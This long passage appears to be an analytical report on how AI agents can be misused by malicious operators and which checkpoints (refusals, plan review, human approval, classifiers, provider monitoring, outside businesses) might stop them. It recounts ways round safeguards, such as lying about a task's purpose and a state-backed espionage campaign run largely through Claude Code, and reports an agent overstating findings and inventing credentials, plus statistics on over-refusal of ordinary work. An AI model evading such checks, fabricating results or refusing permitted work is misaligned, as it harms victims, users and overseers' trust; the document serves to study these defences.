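The victims included a Belgian chemical company. It is unclear how much the lie contributed, because Reuters doesn't report what the agent would have done without it, and most of the agents in the phone study needed no cover story. Such lies probably often help, since chatbots in Tech Against Terrorism's test complied much more when only the stated reason changed. Asking about the purpose, as Claude Sonnet 5 tends to do, may deter a hesitant user or expose a careless one, but a prepared liar will have an answer.

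### The cost of refusing honest work

A refusal that stops a criminal also stops honest users, such as a security tester or a wholesaler chasing a late payer, who ask for the same steps.

Sun and colleagues consider the best-value defence to be a separate model that reads the user's instruction before the agent starts. In their tests, a very small model in this role flagged all 144 misuse tasks but also 11.1% of 144 ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 flagged 9.0% of the ordinary tasks and missed 3.5% of the misuse tasks.

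Because crime is rare, an 11% false-alarm rate would mean that most flagged tasks are honest. If one task in a thousand is malicious, then out of 100,000 tasks the small model would catch all 100 malicious ones and also flag about 11,000 honest ones, or roughly 110 for every malicious one. A company that refused every flagged task would soon lose customers. It might instead examine flagged tasks more closely, which would delay most honest users by only a few seconds.

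Anthropic chose a milder response than refusal for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When the model's safeguards detect a risky subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the safeguards affect users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its index, the older model took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A biologist may therefore find the model close to useless for work, even if someone who plans holidays with it never notices the safeguards.

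Refusals can also reduce safety, because attackers with open-weight models gain an advantage if defenders can't use the best models to find flaws in their own systems. Whether that outweighs the attacks that refusals prevent depends on how many attackers would switch to another model, and nobody has good figures for this.

A provider can avoid part of the dilemma by checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. An employer or a laboratory's address is harder to fake than a claim about a simulation, although an approved organisation could still have a dishonest employee.

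Verification works best for specialised work that few people need, but almost anyone might want an agent to send messages, post reviews, hire someone for an errand or ask for money. A provider could hardly ask every wholesaler to prove that an invoice is real before the wholesaler's agent writes to the shop owner.

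## Showing the plan before the agent acts

When each step of a crime looks harmless on its own, the crime can be recognized only by seeing the steps together. Plan presentation is a checkpoint at which an agent lists the steps it intends to take before acting, so that a person or a program can review them all. It works only if the agent then waits for an answer.

### From Bostrom's genie to plan mode

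In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI a "genie" if it carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on genies, lists a preview as a possible safety feature. The genie would describe what it will do before doing it, so that the person who gave the command could withdraw it.

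A preview helps if the genie has misread its owner's wishes, but does little about an owner who wishes for something terrible. Only a refusal would stop such an owner, and *From Superinelligence*, another set of notes on the book, also lists genies that refuse a command when they predict disastrous consequences.

Coding agents now have something similar, called plan mode. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore them and writes a plan, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan, ask for changes or approve it. When approving it, the user chooses whether to check each edit or let Claude continue without routine prompts.

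Consumer agents have not gone as far. Muse shows its user what it plans to do next, but PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes approvals only for sensitive actions such as purchases. Muse therefore seems to show its plan more to inform the user than to get approval.

The reading group discusses a preview that describes an outcome, whereas a modern plan mostly lists steps. A sample plan in Anthropic's *Plan mode* lists the files that will change, the order of work, the tests that will check the result, and one risk, which is that a server limits how many requests it accepts per second. Readers have to infer from the steps how the work will affect other people.

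### What showing a plan is for

Developers mostly present plan mode as a way to correct misunderstandings. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) explain in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* that Google's coding agent can ask the user questions while it plans, rather than guess what they want. This helps malicious operators as much as honest ones, since both want the agent to get the job right. But answering a question can also make an operator's intentions explicit. If a gang's agent asks how far it may go when a shop owner refuses to pay, the gang's answer gives the provider more evidence of intent than one ambiguous sentence would.

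Seeing the plan can also alert an operator to a harm they didn't foresee. The agent may have interpreted the instruction correctly, while the operator never thought about what carrying it out would involve. The warning will only deter an operator who wants to avoid the harm.

Finally, a plan can let someone other than the operator, such as an employer, the provider or an automated reviewer, see what the agent is about to do. This is the only one of these uses that doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill. Anthropic describes a log that keeps each plan, its revisions and the name of the person who accepted it.

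### The objection from the willing operator

Critics can object that plan presentation asks the wrong person for permission. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The operator reads the plan.
2. A malicious operator wants what the plan contains.
3. So the operator approves the plan, and showing it stops nothing.

The conclusion follows only if nobody except the operator can review the plan and stop the agent. That is true for anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. In the plan modes of coding tools, the user is also the only one who approves the plan, but a provider could add a reviewer for the models it hosts.

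Whether the other premises hold depends on the operator. Suppose three people each tell an agent to make the shop owner pay by Friday.

One operator wants the owner hurt, and the agent's plan includes paying someone to do it. The operator reads the plan and approves it, so the objection is right about the operator's own approval. Showing the plan may even make things worse, because the operator can spot a weak step and fix it before it fails. At this point, only the model, by refusing, or another reader of the plan could stop the agent. Both would have clearer evidence in the plan than in the original instruction, which didn't mention violence.

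Another operator wants the money but would not accept an injury. The second premise is false in this case, because the plan contains something the operator doesn't want. On reading that the owner may end up in hospital, the operator might cancel the plan, but it seems more likely that they would tell the agent to drop the violence and keep the threats. The owner would still be extorted, but not beaten. The objection leaves out this benefit, though it is hard to know how many would-be extortionists would refuse to use violence.

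The warning also depends on the agent mentioning the injury in its plan. *Superintelligence 15* raises a similar problem for Bostrom's preview. An AI summarising a complicated outcome has to pick out the details that its user might object to. If it doesn't know that a detail would bother the user, it probably won't mention it. If it is sure that the user would object, it can avoid the problem without asking. A preview is most useful when the AI suspects that the user might object but isn't certain.

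The last operator approves the plan without reading it. The first premise is false, but showing the plan still doesn't stop anything unless someone else reads it. Better wording wouldn't help, because this operator wouldn't read that either.

Some evidence suggests that people do engage with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests to approve a single step. Most of those rejections probably have nothing to do with harm, since programmers also reject a plan when they want a better one. An extortionist might read a plan just as closely to check that it will bring in money.

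### What a plan can leave out

Even a careful reader can approve a plan without learning what the agent will do, partly because the wording can be too vague. In the shop-owner plan, "Follow up until the money arrives" could mean a polite reminder or a threat against the owner's family. A more detailed plan would remove the ambiguity but be more tiring to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off when people reviewed an agent's work. A list detailed enough to reveal errors was overwhelmingly long, and a summary could hide the errors.

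Agents also decide some steps after showing the plan. Before contacting the shop owner, the agent doesn't know whether the owner will pay, argue or call the police. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a fixed plan from a sequential one, which the agent revises as it sees the results of each step. Whoever approves a sequential plan is partly approving a forecast of what the agent will do. The paper also describes a search plan, in which the agent carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result. A discarded attempt does no harm in a simulation, but a real shop owner would receive the messages from every attempt.

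In a hierarchical plan, a coordinating agent splits the task into smaller goals and assigns them to other agents. Someone reading the plan may see only that another agent will "contact the owner", not how. Anthropic partly addresses this in Claude Code, where an automated reviewer can check each message Claude sends to another agent before it arrives, but the message can be as vague as the plan.

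These gaps can arise even when the agent deceives no one, because a plan is shorter than the work it describes and the agent writes it before it knows how other people will react.

### How well people judge plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. In the study, 248 people worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved. The agent's initial plan was flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

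The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Two groups could edit the plan before the agent started, and the other two had to accept it as it was. In each pair, one group could correct the agent's individual actions, while the other let it run. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

He and colleagues counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across the groups, people's trust was well placed in 75% to 97% of cases for the tasks with correct initial plans, but in only 3% to 27% of cases for the others. The reason for the gap is that people trusted nearly every plan. The results for the two groups that couldn't edit plans imply these levels of trust:

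| Task | Plan | Trusted it (no control over actions) | Trusted it (could correct actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 80% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 89% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 97% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 97% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 84% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 81% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were plausible. These plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what each task required. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice". Another doubted that people need to see the whole plan "as long as the job gets done", an attitude much like that of the operator who doesn't read.

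Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. It also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, because edits damaged the correct plans more than they improved the flawed ones. But editing helped with the currency task, where the original plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. When people could edit the plan, the agent completed the task correctly in 10% to 13% of cases.

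That flaw also shows a limit of the study. Putting two transactions in one step looks fine to anyone who doesn't remember how the software turns a plan into actions, but a participant might notice a planned assault much more easily. The results are therefore stronger evidence about plausible but flawed plans than about openly violent ones. A gang's plan could easily sound plausible, because a wholesaler's plan for collecting an unpaid invoice could have the same headings.

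Making people think harder about a plan may not solve the problem. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to say what a step in the plan assumed, some what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

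In the raw results, people judged less accurately when the plan contained an error. Those asked to think about assumptions missed fewer errors than those asked to think about a failed step, but neither group did significantly better than people who got no question. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks suggested the opposite about both the effect of errors and which question worked better. Relying on either question to make an operator notice a harm would be premature.

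Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies, with 12 people each, on how people check an agent's work. One compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done after it finished the task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the summary that focused most on the process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A later design helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy, and those who missed errors felt more confident than before. A sensible-looking plan might reassure an operator in the same way, though the studies are too small to show how often.

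### A yardstick for the agent's actions

If an agent states its plan first, a reviewer can compare each action with it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents such as robots, distinguishes checks on the whole plan from checks on each action. Checking the plan can stop the agent sooner, but checking each action uses more concrete detail.

In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an automated reviewer receives the current plan together with each action the agent proposes, and can let the action through, block it or send it back with feedback. The shop-owner plan lists only finding out how to reach the owner, asking for the money, following up and reporting back. A payment to a stranger might look ordinary on its own, but it would stand out beside that plan.

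A reviewer can also reject a whole plan and tell the agent what is wrong with it, so that the agent can write a safer one and honest users don't lose the entire task. But according to the robot study, the agent may still end up with an unsafe plan after repeated attempts. A malicious operator could also learn from each rejection which wording to avoid.

Comparing actions with the plan works best if agents normally follow their plans, and they often don't. Oota and colleagues had three models declare plans and then work step by step on tasks in web browsing, programming and a simulated physical world. The agents completed their declared steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They followed long plans least often. On one web-browsing test, a DeepSeek model followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

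A reviewer that raised an alarm whenever an agent broke its declared structure would have flagged 32% to 88% of these runs, even though the tasks were ordinary. Ignoring such breaks would mean missing real warnings.

The test also allowed any number of extra actions between the declared steps. An agent could carry out every step in the shop-owner plan in order, threaten the owner along the way, and still count as having followed its plan.

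*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and took into account work the agent added beyond its plan. In most of these runs, the agent's standing instructions contained a plan for fixing software faults. The researchers scored each run on three fractions: how much of the plan the agent carried out, how much of it was in the right order, and how far the agent avoided kinds of work outside the plan. The overall score is the cube root of their product.

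In the shop owner's case, a crucial addition may lower this score only slightly. Suppose the plan has four headings, and the agent completes them all in order but adds a threat as a fifth kind of work. The first two fractions are 1 and the third is 4/5, so the score is (1 × 1 × 4/5)^(1/3), or about 0.93 out of 1. That may be reasonable for judging a programmer's assistant, but a reviewer looking for crimes has to consider what the agent added as well as how much.

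Liu, Dehghan and colleagues explain that such a plan is only advisory. The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and the plan may lose influence as error messages and files accumulate. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations.

Even an agent that keeps to its plan can get a detail wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result. Almost half of these failures came from wrong details, such as a wrong value for an otherwise correct action. For the shop owner, that could mean a demand sent to the wrong shop.

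Software can make an agent follow its plan more closely. When Oota and colleagues made the agent's software follow the declared structure, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% in the simulated world and from 36% to 44% in programming. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to make agents less useful. But it controls only the structure of the work, so an agent can still make a threat while carrying out a step such as "Follow up until the money arrives".

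A stricter system could make the agent present a new plan before doing anything the old one didn't clearly cover. In the shop owner's case, the agent would have to stop after the owner refuses, when a threat that had been only one possible meaning of a heading becomes a specific next step. But if only the gang receives the new plan, the gang can approve it.

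## Human approval, and who should give it

Human approval means that a person must agree before an agent carries out a step. This protects most users, who would themselves lose the money or the files if something went wrong, but it doesn't protect the shop owner when the gang gives the approval. Whether approval protects a victim therefore depends on who gives it, which could be the operator, the provider, a colleague of the operator, or an outsider such as a bank that already controls one of the steps.

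### How often operators say yes

The best figures on operators come from programmers who use Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

To find out how carefully people check approval requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real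 user. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

Experienced users more often let an agent work without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run this way in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the difference in approvals may instead exist because people who go on to use an agent 750 times trusted it more from the start.

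Others simply get tired of the questions. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

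Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users decided which kinds of action an agent could take without asking, which it had to ask about and which it could never take. Even so, 148 actions that overstepped the task went ahead, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

These studies concern users who meant no harm. When an extortionist approves requests without reading them, the main risk is to the extortionist, who may miss the agent's mistakes. The victim loses a protection only if the extortionist would have refused violence after noticing it in a request. Violence is probably easier to notice in a whole plan than in a single request that follows dozens of others.

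### A spying campaign with human approval

Attackers who do read the requests can be more dangerous. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged "with high confidence" to be sponsored by the Chinese state. That would make it government espionage rather than ordinary crime or terrorism. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

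Claude Code did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. It mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign, according to Anthropic. They decided:

- which organisation to attack
- whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them
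- whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network
- which data to take and keep

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the review. If each organisation required five decisions of ten minutes each, supervising attacks on 30 organisations would take 25 hours.

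Human approval helped this attack because the people giving it wanted the attack to succeed. The agent did the routine work and stopped for permission when the stakes rose. A hospital might reasonably ask for the same kind of human oversight.

The operators also had to check Claude's results carefully, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. They apparently knew enough to do so. A beginner with the same agent might have approved a plan that relied on passwords like these.

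Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It could see only what happened on its own service, and its report neither names the victims nor gives the evidence that a state was responsible. Anthropic says less experienced groups can now "potentially" carry out attacks like this, but GTG-1002 was well funded and had built its own software to direct Claude, so the case is better evidence of how skilled attackers divide the work. Criminals have since divided the work in a similar way, as in the Rhysida case.

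Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had got into several networks.

### What the provider can see and stop

A provider can see the operator's instruction, the agent's plan, the steps that pass through its service and often the account's earlier activity. It can refuse the task, block a single step or close the account. It usually can't tell whether the operator's claims about the outside world are true, such as whether a shop owner owes money.

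OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how human review works for ChatGPT. Automated systems look for signs of harm in what users write and how they behave. When they flag a conversation or an account, trained staff read it in context and look for patterns over time, which helps with plans whose steps look harmless one by one. The staff can dismiss the case, pass it on for a closer look or ban the user, who can appeal.

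Providers catch offenders this way. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers and to people posing as law firms and American officials. A list of bans can't show what share of offenders a provider catches, because it leaves out the ones the provider misses. Staff who read a conversation afterwards also aren't approving anything. Their review would be a checkpoint only if the system held the agent's next step until they had decided.

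Software is fast enough to check an agent's actions as it works. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace the user's approval in Claude Code with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks potentially damaging actions before they happen. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Its performance didn't decline over a long session.

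Auto mode protects users from their own agents, so the 89% figure isn't the chance of stopping a criminal. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager, it makes an honest mistake, an outsider hijacks it, or it is misaligned. The list doesn't include a malicious user. The classifier checks, among other things, whether the user authorised the action, so a gang's clear order to send a threat could make approval more likely. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but a user can switch auto mode off and proceed anyway.

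A provider could use the same kind of classifier to check whether an action would harm someone other than the user. That would require judging the user's purpose as well as their wishes, and picking out a few criminals from a very large number of honest people.

### One real alarm in a thousand

Suppose that agents write 1 billion plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful plans and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The alarms break down as follows:

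- Harmful plans flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Harmless plans flagged: 999,999,000 × 0.001 = 999,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 990 / (990 + 999,999), or about 0.1%

So only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of harmless plans. An alarm is still useful, because it raises the chance that a plan is harmful from one in a million to about 1 in 1,000. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common harmful plans are. If there were 100,000 of them instead of 1,000, about 1 alarm in 11 would be real.

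A second check of the flagged plans can greatly improve these odds. If it had the same error rates as the detector, and its errors were independent of the detector's, it would keep 980 of the harmful plans and only about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be real.

That is too optimistic, because the two checks would tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the harmless plans that set off the detector, such as a security tester's job or an angry wholesaler's letter, resemble crimes, so they may well set off the next check too.

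Auto mode gives a more realistic idea because it also works in two stages. A quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. After a slower check of everything the filter had flagged, only 0.4% were still blocked, or about 1 in 21 of the false alarms. The slower check also raised the share of dangerous actions that the system missed from 6.6% to 17%, which means that about 89% of the dangerous actions the filter had caught stayed blocked. The table applies these two rates to the billion plans.

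| Review | Harmful plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 990 | 999,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| With a second check whose mistakes are unrelated | 980 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |
| With a second check like auto mode's | About 880 | About 47,000 | About 1 in 54 |

The last row is approximate because Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 dangerous actions, all from its own employees' sessions, and criminals may be harder or easier to catch than overeager agents.

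The second check greatly reduces the work of reading alarms. At five minutes each, a million alarms would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 42 people. The 48,000 alarms in the last row would take two people a year. If agents wrote a billion plans every day, the provider would need about 15,000 people without the second check and about 730 with it. These people would also see more than 50 harmless plans for every harmful one, and might start dismissing alarms as automatically as the testers approved commands.

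How accurate an alarm has to be depends on what the provider does when it goes off. Delaying a million plans for a few seconds would annoy one user in a thousand. Banning those users would be unfair to nearly all of them, and reporting them to the police would be much worse.

### Bans and identity checks

A banned user can move to another account, as Boko Haram's trained users did after refusals. OpenAI says it also bans a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones.

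An identity check would make a ban last longer, because a banned person would need a new identity to return, not just a new email address. It could also deter people who don't want their name attached to a crime, and help the police find offenders afterwards. But it wouldn't show what someone intends, so a first-time offender with a real passport would pass. Others might pass under a false identity, as North Korean workers have done in job interviews.

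Identity checks would mainly burden honest users. Some have no suitable documents, and others wouldn't want to give a copy to an AI company. It seems more reasonable to ask for identification before an agent can do something unusually risky than before it can book a table. Anthropic already does something similar by limiting its Mythos models to verified organisations.

### Reports to the police

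OpenAI tells the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI says it made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, and that they are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that little can be learned from this number because OpenAI didn't say how many reports led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

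One of the two news stories OpenAI linked to as support is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. He is accused of telling ChatGPT, in conversations spread across two months, that he planned to attack the police and to kill his son, who was eight. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's report may have saved the boy's life if the man was serious, but if he wasn't, it led to his being held on the basis of only one side of a conversation.

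In September 2026 the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province and the local school board allege that OpenAI flagged the account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and chose not to tell the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that these claims are untested and that no court has applied a duty to notify the authorities to an AI company.

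A company can reduce the risk of missing a killer by reporting users on weaker evidence, but it will then report more innocent people. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the dispute as one between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality.

Mistaken reports are only part of the privacy objection. A provider has to scan everybody's conversations to find a few hundred dangerous people. An agent may also have access to its user's email, purchases and calendar, so there is much more to scan than with a chatbot. People with violent thoughts who fear a report may stop talking to anyone about them, or switch to a model that nobody monitors. A government could also press providers to report political dissent. CSIS warns that AI will strengthen counterterrorism "often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties".

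Defenders of reporting can answer that humans read very few people's conversations. Software does the scanning, staff see only what it flags, and OpenAI says it limits their access and binds them to confidentiality. Police can also obtain conversations without the company volunteering them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 28 emergency requests.

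This is a fairly good answer when the threat is imminent violence and the threshold for reporting is high. It is a weaker answer to the danger that the threshold will fall, because the company sets its own rules and outsiders can't check how often it is wrong. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including the number of reports by country or the number of bans.

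A provider can also block an agent from sending a threatening message or making a suspicious purchase without telling anyone, which harms a wrongly suspected user far less than a visit from the police. But blocking a step does not stop a user who is ready to continue without the agent.

Other kinds of reporting already happen on a much larger scale. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. The material in these cases is often illegal in itself, and software can compare an image with known illegal ones. A plan for violence can't be matched this way, so someone has to judge what the writer means to do.

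### A second person in the organisation

Some organisations might not want a provider to judge their employees' purposes, and could have a colleague do it instead. One employee would give the agent its goal, and a second would have to approve before the agent spent money or contacted customers. The second employee may know things the provider can't, such as whether a wholesaler's invoice is real.

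This could stop a dishonest employee or catch an agent that an outsider has hijacked. Claude Code already allows a version of this, in which an organisation's administrators can list actions that auto mode must never permit, even when an employee asks for them. Because administrators decide once, in advance, they don't tire of reviewing requests.

A colleague who answers requests one at a time would have the same trouble as the testers. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). They might do worse if each assumed the other was checking.

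Requiring a second person's approval does not help when everyone in the organisation wants the crime, as in a gang, where the approver would be another member. It also does not help against a lone attacker, who has no colleagues.

### Banks, pharmacies, shops and labour platforms

Outsiders who control a step in an agent's plan don't answer to the operator. They can refuse a harmful purchase or payment without knowing that an agent is involved.

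| Outsider | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company | Who pays whom, how much, and earlier payments | A payment |
| Pharmacy | The medicine, the prescription and the customer's other orders there | A sale |
| Shop | The goods, the delivery address and earlier orders | A sale or a delivery |
| Labour platform | The job, who posted it and that account's other jobs | A listing, and sometimes the worker's pay |

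Each of them sees only a small part of the plan, as did the online doctor whom Claude deceived. Any doctor who relies on what a patient reports can be deceived in the same way.

Banks probably have the most practice, since they already look for fraud and money laundering across millions of payments. CSIS notes that financial surveillance continues to improve. A bank can recognise an odd pattern of payments without understanding the plan behind it. It has less control over a Bitcoin ransom, which can move without a bank's approval. However, an exchange may check the person who converts the Bitcoin into ordinary money.

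A labour platform is the outsider most likely to see several steps together. If an agent posts all five of its errands on one platform, the platform could compare them, and a suspicious worker could report one. Much depends on whether the platform is willing to look, and RentAHuman's lack of openness gives little reason to expect that it would.

Agents may also remove some of the clues that outsiders use. A shop assistant might notice that a customer is nervous or can't explain what a product is for, but an agent ordering online shows no nerves and can explain the purchase fluently. Some businesses have responded by trying to block all agents, as the restaurant booking service Resy has, but this also turns away people who only want an agent to book them a table.

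Each company sees only its own records, but companies could share them so that someone could connect a purchase in one shop with a payment or a job elsewhere. This would expose far more about ordinary people than a provider's scan of its own service does. It would also have the same base-rate problem, because many harmless customers rent a van and buy tools in the same week.

### When there is no provider

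When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider can close their account or call the police, so only outsiders are left to approve the agent's actions. The operator can also remove the agent's requests for approval.

CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on one day in May 2026, though this overstates the choice because many are altered copies of a much smaller set of originals. CSIS says the models' independent developers have had little incentive to add safeguards. Hugging Face can take a model down, and a company that rents out computers can drop a customer, but neither can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

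How much protection remains depends on the crime. Someone planning a physical attack usually still has to get past sellers, carriers or landlords, while a thief who breaks in over the internet may face only the victim's security staff until he tries to collect the money.

If the gang ran its agent on its own computer, the first outsider to handle the threat to the shop owner would be a phone or email company. It might block a sender after hundreds of threats, but probably not after one. The owner would then have to decide whether to pay or call the police, and a bank clerk might ask what the payment was for.

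## What the operator does not know, and why it matters

Operators can refuse only the steps they understand, and many understand very little of what their agents do. Their ignorance might make harm more likely, and it might also change how much blame they deserve. Blame doesn't always match the harm done. For example, a careless operator whose agent puts someone in hospital may deserve less blame than one who intends to kill but whose agent accomplishes nothing.

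### Four kinds of ignorance

An operator's ignorance can take these forms:

- Ignorance of the method: the operator knows what harm the agent will do but not how.
- Ignorance of the scale or severity: the operator expects one nasty message and the agent sends three hundred, or the operator expects a fright and somebody gets hurt.
- Ignorance of the wrong: the operator doesn't know that the agent is doing anything wrong.
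- Chosen ignorance: the operator suspects something and takes care not to find out.

Chosen ignorance is defined by how someone came not to know something, so it can overlap with the other forms, which are defined by what the person doesn't know. A person can choose to stay ignorant of the method, the severity or the wrong itself.

An operator can fail to realize that an agent's action is wrong because of a mistake about facts or a mistake about rules. A wholesaler may not know that the agent threatened a debtor, or may know but think it is acceptable to threaten debtors. A mistake about rules is usually a poor excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light, unaware that this is forbidden. The driver is still responsible because anyone who drives has a duty to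 know the rule.

### Five wholesalers and one broken arm

Suppose the shop owner really does owe a wholesaler money, and the wholesaler tells an agent to make the owner pay by Friday. The agent pays a stranger to visit the shop. The stranger pushes the owner over, and the owner breaks an arm.

This story could have five versions, each with a different wholesaler. All five type the same sentence and want only their money, but they differ in what they knew before the visit.

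| Wholesaler | What they knew or believed | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | She read the plan, which said that a man would hurt the owner | Nothing important |
| Ben | The agent would have the owner hurt | How, when or by whom |
| Clara | The agent would frighten the owner | That anyone would touch the owner |
| David | The agent would ask for the money politely | That it would do anything wrong |
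| Eva | The agent might well use violence | Whether it would, because she closed the plan unread |

The injury is the same in every case, so it can't show which wholesaler is the most dangerous. That depends on how often people like each of them would end up causing such an injury.

### When knowing would have helped

Operators can't correct, limit or stop actions they don't know about. Clara and David would have cancelled the visit if they had known about it, so their ignorance led to the owner's broken arm. Anna did know, but that didn't help the owner, and telling Ben the details wouldn't have helped either. Eva is harder to judge, but her reluctance to read the plan suggests she might have found it difficult to go ahead after reading it. Ignorance therefore adds most to the danger when the operator has scruples.

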